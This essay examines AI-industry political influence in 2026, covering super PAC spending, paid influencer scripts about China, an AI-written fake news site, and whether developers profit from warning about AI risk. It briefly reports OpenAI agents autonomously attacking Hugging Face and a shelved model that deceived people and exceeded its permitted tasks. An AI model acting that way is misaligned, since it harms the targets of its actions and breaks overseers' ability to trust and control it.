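A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, and it must name its donors in public filings. Leading the Future is a super PAC that backers of the AI industry launched in 2025, with the aim of replacing strict state rules with a single federal framework. Its network also includes a non-profit group, Build American AI, which does not have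 to name its donors. People call such money "dark money". Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a database page built from election filings, gives these figures for the 2026 elections:

| Organisation | Purpose | Raised | Spent on races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lead super PAC, which funds the others | $75.1 million | Through the committees below |
| Think Big | Super PAC for Democratic races | $5.5 million | $18.7 million |
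| American Mission | Super PAC for Republican races | $250,000 | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Super PAC for candidates who support data centres | None | $2.5 million |
| Build American AI | Non-profit that campaigns on issues | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million. These donations make up about 93 per cent of the $80.8 million in the filings. NOTUS, a Washington news site, also lists the venture capitalists Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity among the main donors in 2025. The network announced a total of more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Build American AI's undisclosed donors may account for some of the difference.

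OpenAI's connection to the network is disputed. Lehane took part in early conversations about the network and has said he is no longer involved in running it. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given neither any support. In June 2026 it wrote that no outside political group spoke for it. The newsletter Obsolete, written by a critic of the company, collected these denials along with evidence that few people in Washington believe them. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, said congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist. OpenAI again denied being one.

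The filings show that OpenAI's president gave money, but not that the company did. If Kasten is right, Leading the Future still benefits from OpenAI's name, even though OpenAI says the group does not represent it.

The super PACs spent $37.6 million on supporting and attacking candidates, a different way of influencing policy from borrowing someone's authority. Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored an AI safety law as a state legislator. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs, including a rival network that favours tighter rules, had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026)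 found that most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' money in competitive races had backed losing candidates.

### Build American AI's influencers

Build American AI's job was to change public opinion on the issues. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at launch that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months. Leading the Future's two heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told Axios that they would "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" and challenge misinformation from "ideological groups".

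In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed in WIRED that the group was also paying social media influencers. She learned of this when SM4, the marketing agency running the campaign, invited her to take part, and several other creators confirmed that they had received similar invitations. Marketing agencies were offering, for example, $5,000 for a single TikTok video. An SM4 employee said the client wanted "a push to mention China and America and why beating China is so important".

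The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reproduces parts of Lorenz's article, including a sample script. The speaker begins "I just learned" and describes how determined China is to overtake the United States in AI. She worries that China could get personal data about her and her children and take American jobs, and ends by saying she is on "Team USA".

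According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, influencers in the campaign first praised American AI in ordinary posts about family routines or personal productivity, and the messages about China came later. The suggested scripts had creators talk about AI while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

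Around April 2026, Megan Linke and Uche Madson each promoted American AI in a post labelled as an advertisement, but neither said who the advertiser was. Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, described how AI keeps her organised and said that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Madson told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI would help the country lead in innovation and job creation. The $5,000 offer was for videos about China, so Linke and Madson may have earned a different amount.

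People already worry that AI companies will take their data and that AI will take their jobs. The script reframes both worries by making China the cause, so the natural remedy becomes faster American development instead of rules for American companies. The campaign therefore plays down one risk by raising alarm about another. A viewer could find the video frightening and come away less inclined to support regulating AI.

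The influencers offered familiarity rather than expertise. Few people would ask a parenting influencer how far Chinese AI has advanced, and by saying "I just learned", she presents herself as new to the subject. But her followers may have watched her children grow up, and may trust her as they would a friend. Walton's questions about expertise are little use here, because the influencer doesn't claim any. It is more useful to ask who wrote the script, which the advertising label didn't disclose. Build American AI had also asked for creators with left-leaning audiences, who might have been more sceptical if the message had visibly come from investors.

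The Tech Oversight Project complains about missing information, but it mentions that a Republican operative answered WIRED's request for comment without including the answer. It also describes the network as funded by "OpenAI, Palantir" and Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman is OpenAI's president and Lonsdale co-founded the software company Palantir, but a founder's donation is not a company donation.

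### The news site

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) that Chen did not exist, that software had written most of the site, and that Leading the Future appeared to be paying for it.

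Johnston's evidence that the site was automated is strong. An AI detector classified 69 per cent of the site's 94 articles as fully machine-written and 28 per cent as partly machine-written. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's public code also contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and instructions for an "AI interviewer". The site published 42 articles that its automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

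The site borrowed some real authority from Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School. He answered its questions believing he was helping independent journalists, and his name then appeared in an article about hiring.

Johnston's evidence about who was behind the site is less direct. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, was one of the very few people who had shared its articles on Twitter. The site quoted Hynes as a source, and its articles often favoured Novus's clients. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. These connections don't prove that Leading the Future ordered or paid for anything, and only about 15 per cent of the articles were about AI. Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*.

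Leading the Future's reply partly confirmed the connection. Obsolete reports that the group said it had not known about the platform, that an outside contractor appeared to have used it, and that the group had ended the contractor's work. So the site did have a link to the network, but nothing public shows that the network's leaders directed it. Johnston had qualified his claim with "If I'm right". About a week later, the campaigners at the Tech Oversight Project dropped that qualification, as companies also do with their sources, and stated that his research had "exposed that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site".

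The site probably influenced very few people. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) called it "a dismal failure" with almost no traffic, and found that it had published nothing since Johnston's report.

### "The risks are speculative"

This argument depends on what AI systems can do, so scientists make it. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so anyone who wants to answer Hinton and Bengio's warning about extinction can cite a scientist with the same prize. LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". In a 2019 *Scientific American* essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, which evolution gave to humans and which a machine would have no reason to share. LeCun also thinks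 that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence.

He has had a commercial interest throughout. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to run its AI research. Meta later released powerful models for anyone to download, a practice that strict liability rules could threaten. He left at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, which gives him a new reason to want investors to believe language models are limited.

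Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's main AI research team, said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He now runs a fund that creates AI start-ups, sells courses on AI and sits on Amazon's board. In 2023, he accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to hold back competitors who give their models away, which suggests that he does not simply repeat what big companies want.

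Both men held these views long before the lobbying battles that began in 2023, so those campaigns can't have given them their opinions. Their employers might still have influenced them, since both were working for AI companies when they made the early statements. But companies can affect the debate more simply, by choosing which experts to quote. Suppose that 30 of 100 experts sincerely think the risks are speculative. A company can quote three of the 30 accurately, but an audience that hears only from those three will get a false picture of expert opinion.

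LeCun's argument about the desire to dominate has also become harder to apply to every kind of risk. According to Obsolete, it emerged in 2026 that OpenAI's agents had autonomously carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is a real case of AI taking harmful actions that no person directed. It doesn't show that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun's argument has to be judged on its merits.

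LeCun's position also fits poorly with the argument about China. He doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, while Lehane told the White House that American companies were approaching it and had to get there before China. An industry campaign can cite both men against the same bill, even though they contradict each other about how close the technology is.

### "More evidence is needed"

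California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed in 2024, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt academics, small companies and developers who share their models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li's standing when she opposed the bill. Li had co-founded a start-up, World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill. Her concern for academic research was consistent with her career, but readers also needed to know about the investment.

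Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. One of his objections was that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. He then asked Li and other experts to help the state work out what rules the evidence supported.

Waiting for evidence is sensible when a hasty rule could do damage and the evidence is likely to arrive. Critics are suspicious of calls to wait partly because tobacco companies made them for decades. It also matters who holds the evidence and whether they have to share it. Companies know the most about their own models, and under Lehane's 2025 proposal they would have kept the government informed about AI risks "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would have received protection from state rules. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Newsom had already vetoed it. Under those terms, a company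 could withhold the evidence the government was waiting for.

The experts California asked for evidence reported in June 2025 and recommended, among other things, that developers disclose more about their safety practices. Three months later, Newsom signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

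## Do AI developers gain from warning about AI?

When David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", his White House position gave authority to a complaint that critics of the industry had made for years. They argue that by warning that AI could destroy humanity, a company also tells customers and investors that its product is extraordinarily powerful. If they are right, an AI developer can benefit as much from warning about risk as from dismissing it.

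### The charge

The law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark in 2023, soon after the extinction statement came out, that "doomsaying is great marketing." Businesses and governments that hear how powerful AI is may worry more about falling behind competitors who buy it than about extinction.

The communication scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, extends the argument to investors. AI companies have spent enormous sums without yet showing that they can earn them back, so they need to sell something that justifies the spending. An investor who believes that AI could wipe out civilisation will easily believe that it can do routine office work, such as answering email.

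Calo also argued that alarm draws attention away from present harms. Discussing a hypothetical catastrophe costs a company little, while fixing models that produce false information, discriminate or use a lot of energy is expensive and annoys shareholders. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument to the BBC in May 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she described the companies as saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.

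Finally, alarm may lead to rules, such as a licensing requirement, that only large firms can afford to follow.

Warnings about AI can benefit its developers even when the people giving them are sincere. Calo thought most of the people who signed the extinction statement were genuinely worried, and Serazio writes that the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. A sincere scientist might even be more useful to a company than a cynical one, because she is more convincing.

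### Criti-hype, bootleggers and Baptists

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and makes them sound frightening. He argued that academics and journalists often do this. Suppose a firm claims that its hiring software can read an applicant's character from a video. A critic who warns that the software will expose our innermost selves is advertising it, when the real problem may be that it doesn't work.

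In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) applies the word "criti-hype" to companies that criticise themselves in order to promote their technology. In either use, criti-hype is exaggerated by definition, so anyone who uses the label has to show first that the claims are exaggerated. Jones says there is no evidence for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. But he accepts that AI might build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, dangers that make up a good part of the companies' warnings.

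In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how a financial interest and a moral principle can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it on religious grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from a day without legal competition. The bootleggers could benefit without ever meeting the Baptists, who gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban.

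The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He cast researchers who sincerely fear extinction as the Baptists and executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. Andreessen also had a financial interest, since his firm owns shares in start-ups that strict rules might burden. Opponents of strict rules also include people with sincere concerns, such as academics who worry that regulation will harm open research. Executives could profit from regulation whether or not AI is dangerous.

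### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. The company published samples and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, warning that people could use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. Journalists wrote headlines calling the model too dangerous to release. Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and some objected that they couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have.

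OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August, two recent computer science graduates built their own copy of the full model. In November, OpenAI published the original, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

During those nine months, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, in July. A critic can reasonably say that the headlines did not hurt the company's finances. But a young company with an impressive new model would have attracted investors anyway, so the sequence of events can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the model.

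OpenAI's warning was early but not absurd. The automated news site that Tyler Johnston investigated in 2026 did roughly what OpenAI had described, although it used far better software and still had almost no readers.

### Altman's call for licences

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that failed to meet safety standards. He added that new rules should leave room for smaller companies and open-source projects.

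The hearing looked a lot like Yandle's coalition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, sat beside Altman and also asked for a new agency, so senators could support the idea without relying on an executive's word. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred rules for particular risky uses, although IBM could have afforded a licence more easily than almost any other company.

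Altman's enthusiasm for regulation depended on the rule. Calo noted that Altman threatened to withdraw from Europe if EU regulation became too burdensome, a threat he soon took back. In 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership. The same year, Chris Lehane asked the White House for a voluntary partnership and protection from state rules.

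This reversal makes it hard to treat the 2023 testimony as a settled conviction. It also fits poorly with the theory that Altman wanted licensing in order to keep out competitors. OpenAI had more competitors in 2025 than in 2023, including Chinese developers that gave their models away, so a barrier to entry should have become more attractive. Perhaps OpenAI had come to expect licensing to delay its own products more than its competitors'.

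### Claude Mythos

Seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic made a similar announcement about a much more capable model. Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, combine several into one attack and write the code to exploit them, according to Tech Brew (2026). Anthropic did not offer the model for general sale, but gave a group of large technology companies access under the name Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic published 244 pages about the model, its first such document for a model it wasn't selling.

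That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting in Washington about the risk of cyberattacks. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) described the meeting as urgent, but Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that many of the bankers were already in town for an industry meeting. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed this in a television interview. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury" and went through the risks "to make sure that they were aware of them".

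Other writers soon used the meeting as proof of the model's power. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, an article on the AI product website AI Tool Briefing, said that the model's debut had "triggered an emergency government meeting". *When the Fed and Treasury call an emergency meeting, listen*, a post on the blog of Melih Abdulhayoğlu, who founded the security company Comodo, opened by calling the officials' action "almost without precedent". It listed five banks whose chiefs they had summoned but did not mention the bankers' existing travel plans. Bessent and Powell had warned banks to prepare for a danger, but these retellings treated the warning as an official endorsement of a product.

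Anthropic wrote neither piece, and it didn't need to. A company can gain from borrowed authority while other people do the borrowing.

The meeting's value as evidence depends on what the officials knew. If their own specialists had tested Mythos, their concern was some evidence beyond Anthropic's claims. If they were only passing on what Anthropic had told them, they were close to what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, however senior they were. The officials may also have been right to act before anyone could check the claims, because a bank that prepares for an exaggerated threat loses less than one that ignores a real threat.

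Withholding the model cost Anthropic sales, which counts in favour of its stated reason. But the company had other possible reasons to limit access. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic later admitted underestimating how much computing power it would need. A company short of computing power can't serve every customer, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell makes a better impression than announcing a shortage. The admission doesn't show that a shortage drove the decision.

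### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on X that both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

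Within days, the post had more than 150 million views, by the count of Fortune (2026). Reporters then gathered similar estimates from better-known people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives these:

| Person | Estimate | Of what | Connection to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade | Works at Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI | Left Google in 2023 |
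| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe, loosely defined | Runs SpaceX, which develops AI |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Runs Anthropic |

The percentages are not directly comparable because they refer to different outcomes and mostly give no date. Amodei's phrase could cover a permanent dictatorship, for example. Nevertheless, in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) describes Amodei's estimate as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", a stronger claim than Amodei's own words.

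Many people suspected a publicity campaign because Anthropic was about to go public. Axios wrote that observers widely saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Coxon's finances don't fit the marketing explanation well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned OpenAI shares, so he might benefit if his warning made all frontier AI look more valuable, but he had also accused OpenAI by name of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and had probably been there long enough to own shares, so his agreement with Coxon is less convincing as a financial sacrifice.

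Anthropic's response was also cautious. A spokesperson said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A company that wanted to spread Coxon's message would probably not have answered him with reassurance, although claiming to be careful with a dangerous technology is also a sales message.

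The warning then gained some official standing through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs a monitor collecting reports of AI incidents. The monitor's entry, OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), classified the resignation as an AI incident or hazard. An AI system generated the summary, and the OECD warns readers in a notice above it not to present the monitor's contents as its official view. Anyone who cited "the OECD" for Coxon's claim would be borrowing the organisation's authority despite that notice.

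The 150 million views of Coxon's post did not make him more likely to be right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post with a similar resignation message from 2024 by Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI. Leike's message drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since many Americans had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted. He also describes an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they meet it, whether it is true or false.

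### What became of the share sale

The sale was in preparation long before Coxon resigned. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US financial regulator, and it published the full document on 26 October. Risk factors took up more than 90 pages, and the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills counted 69,800 words in the section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

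The existential risk warning in Anthropic's prospectus could serve as advertising, but it also has a legal explanation. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) points out that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. A long list of dangers also protects the company if investors later sue, so its lawyers had good reason to include too much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction himself, thought the prospectus said too little. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) argues that it mentions existential risk only briefly, plays the danger down "quite a lot" and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If fear attracted investors, Anthropic would have had reason to emphasise the danger instead.

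Anthropic's warnings about AI did not scare investors away from its shares. The company listed them on 19 November at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering in history. The price ended the first day 17 per cent higher, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

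Investors in an AI company may fully believe its warnings about AI, and may have invested for other reasons. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. If it does, her shares will be worthless, but so will her savings and her house. Her choice of investment therefore matters only in the other 90 per cent of cases, and in most of those a leading AI company may be worth a great deal. A smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack for which Anthropic had to pay damages, would hurt her much more as a shareholder.

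The founders' financial interest is smaller than the valuation suggests. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the seven founders plan to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That would leave them about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. This is still a large interest, and founders can also want their company to win for reasons other than money.

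### Three replies to the charge

Katja Grace, who has worked on AI risk for most of her career, replies to the cruder version of the charge in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. In 2009, when she first stayed with people who worried about AI, there were about twenty of them in the area south of San Francisco. DeepMind was founded the following year, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2016, when OpenAI was a year old and had little to sell, Grace led a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

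This refutes the claim that chief executives invented the idea, but leaves open whether they use it. One of Grace's readers made that distinction in a comment, and another pointed out that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to start AI companies. The founders' belief may therefore be sincere and still be unusually common among people who profit from it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely gave a different reply in late 2024. If talk of extinction were good for business, he reasoned, the largest technology companies should do a lot of it. He found nearly the opposite. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, Jeff Bezos called the danger of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the only head of a top technology firm who openly described AI as an existential risk.

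Lovely's evidence makes it very unlikely that the whole industry uses alarm as a strategy, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that alarm helps a few specialised developers. Microsoft has a huge existing business and many nervous corporate customers, while a young company that needs billions of dollars has to persuade investors that it is building something unprecedented.

But even these developers have tended to sound more cheerful as the sums of money involved grew. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, while his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. That same year, when Anthropic needed a great deal of capital, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how well AI could go. This suggests that optimism sells better and that commercial pressure affects what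 executives say, which is a reason to be cautious about their reassurances as well as their warnings.

Philosophers have given the claim about distraction its most careful treatment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates it as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer the debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI. The second is that, if it has those effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today.

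Swoboda and colleagues find the premises weak. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Against the claim that executives dominate, they note that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement. People from AI companies were still prominent among the first names on the list.

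One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so the paper also has an interest behind it. Its arguments don't depend on trusting him, though. They show that critics have asserted a causal link without demonstrating it, but they don't rule the link out. Calo's version of the critics' argument rests on the claim that money and attention are finite, so a legislature that spends time on extinction has less time for biased software. Survey experiments can test whether people's concern works like that.

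### Self-interest against sincere belief

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He compares the companies to a carmaker that announces its trucks may burst into flames but says it can't stop making them while less careful carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe the warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money.

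Newport leaves out a third position, which Anthropic holds. A developer may think that AI is very dangerous, that others will build it regardless, and that the world is safer if careful people stay at the front. This reasoning is suspiciously convenient, since acting on it would also make the company rich. But it has implications that an observer can check. Such a developer should want a rule that slows everybody, even if it won't slow down alone. In July 2026, Lichtenberg reports, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support "deliberately pacing" AI development. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic makes clear in the prospectus that it will not pace itself alone.

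More generally, the two motives lead to different expectations:

| Question | Self-interest predicts | Sincere belief predicts |
|---|---|---|
| When do warnings become louder? | When the company needs money or attention | When models become more capable |
| What rules does the company support? | Rules that hurt its rivals more | Rules that restrict the company too |
| What happens when caution is expensive? | The company keeps selling | The company accepts some losses |
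| What happens when a warning becomes a liability? | The company goes quiet | The company keeps warning |

The first row is almost useless in practice, because companies tend to raise money when they have a more capable model to show. Acts that hurt a company's own interests are better evidence, but only if the company expected the loss and a cynical company would have refused to accept it.

A test case came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

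OpenAI's decision not to release the model is good evidence that its safety tests can affect what it sells, since a company that regarded danger purely as a marketing theme would probably have released it. The decision is only modest evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders fear extinction, because the company also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A deceptive assistant that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, so another accident could have been ruinous. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

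In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and argued that such rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. The sum was little more than a quarter of what Leading the Future raised, and a tiny fraction of what Anthropic later raised from investors. But the donation made the company powerful enemies, and a firm that only wanted to look responsible could have done so more cheaply.

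Anthropic endorsed the California law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups would be exempt from those duties, so the law would do little to hold back small competitors. It could burden large competitors that had done less to prepare than Anthropic, which already published a safety policy of the kind the law requires. In Yandle's terms, Anthropic may therefore have been both a Baptist, supporting the law on principle, and a bootlegger, benefiting from it commercially.

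Anthropic made a more expensive decision about the US military. Nolan reports that the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it significant harm however the case ended. This is the clearest example of the company giving up business for a stated principle, although the principle concerned how governments use AI, not extinction.

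### Executives' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the defendants' own words, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Amodei's 25 per cent figure and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It then adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

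The plaintiffs borrow authority too, by quoting the executives' warnings. The executives' expertise makes a warning impressive to investors, but it also makes it useful to people who want to close their laboratories, and a company can't easily call its own chief executive ignorant. The groups also list cases in which AI agents broke into computer systems. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

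The lawsuit shows that warning about AI can be expensive, but it is little help in explaining why executives did it. Altman can't have considered this lawsuit when he joked about the end of the world eleven years earlier. What executives say from now on will be more revealing, because they know that lawyers are collecting their statements. A week later, before he rang the opening bell, Amodei told his audience that AI would go very differently "if we are obsessed with safety", which kept the warning but made his own company sound like the remedy.

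### A profitable warning that came true

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it warned that AI could find serious flaws in widely used software and that rival models might soon be able to do the same. The company stood to gain from this warning, and part of what it claimed has since been tested.

On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency repairs for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google. Word of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers would use AI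 to exploit the flaws before they were repaired.

Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks at that point. The researchers had used AI for defence, which was also Anthropic's stated purpose for Project Glasswing.

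The models that found the two flaws in PHP belonged to Anthropic's competitors, so the discovery supports the broader warning without anyone having to take Anthropic's word for it. It does not confirm every claim about Mythos. Anthropic did have a commercial interest in the April announcement, but anyone who dismissed it as marketing would have missed a real danger. Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk is a separate matter because it depends on whether people can control far more capable systems.

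## How do sellers of AI protection use trusted names?

Safety vendors sell protection from AI, so they can warn about it without frightening away their own customers, as an AI developer might. Security companies sell software that blocks AI-written phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) or monitors a client's own AI agents. Deepfake detectors look for signs that a computer generated a voice or video. Red-teamers attack a client's AI system to find its weaknesses before criminals do, auditors check a system against a standard, and insurers cover some of the losses.

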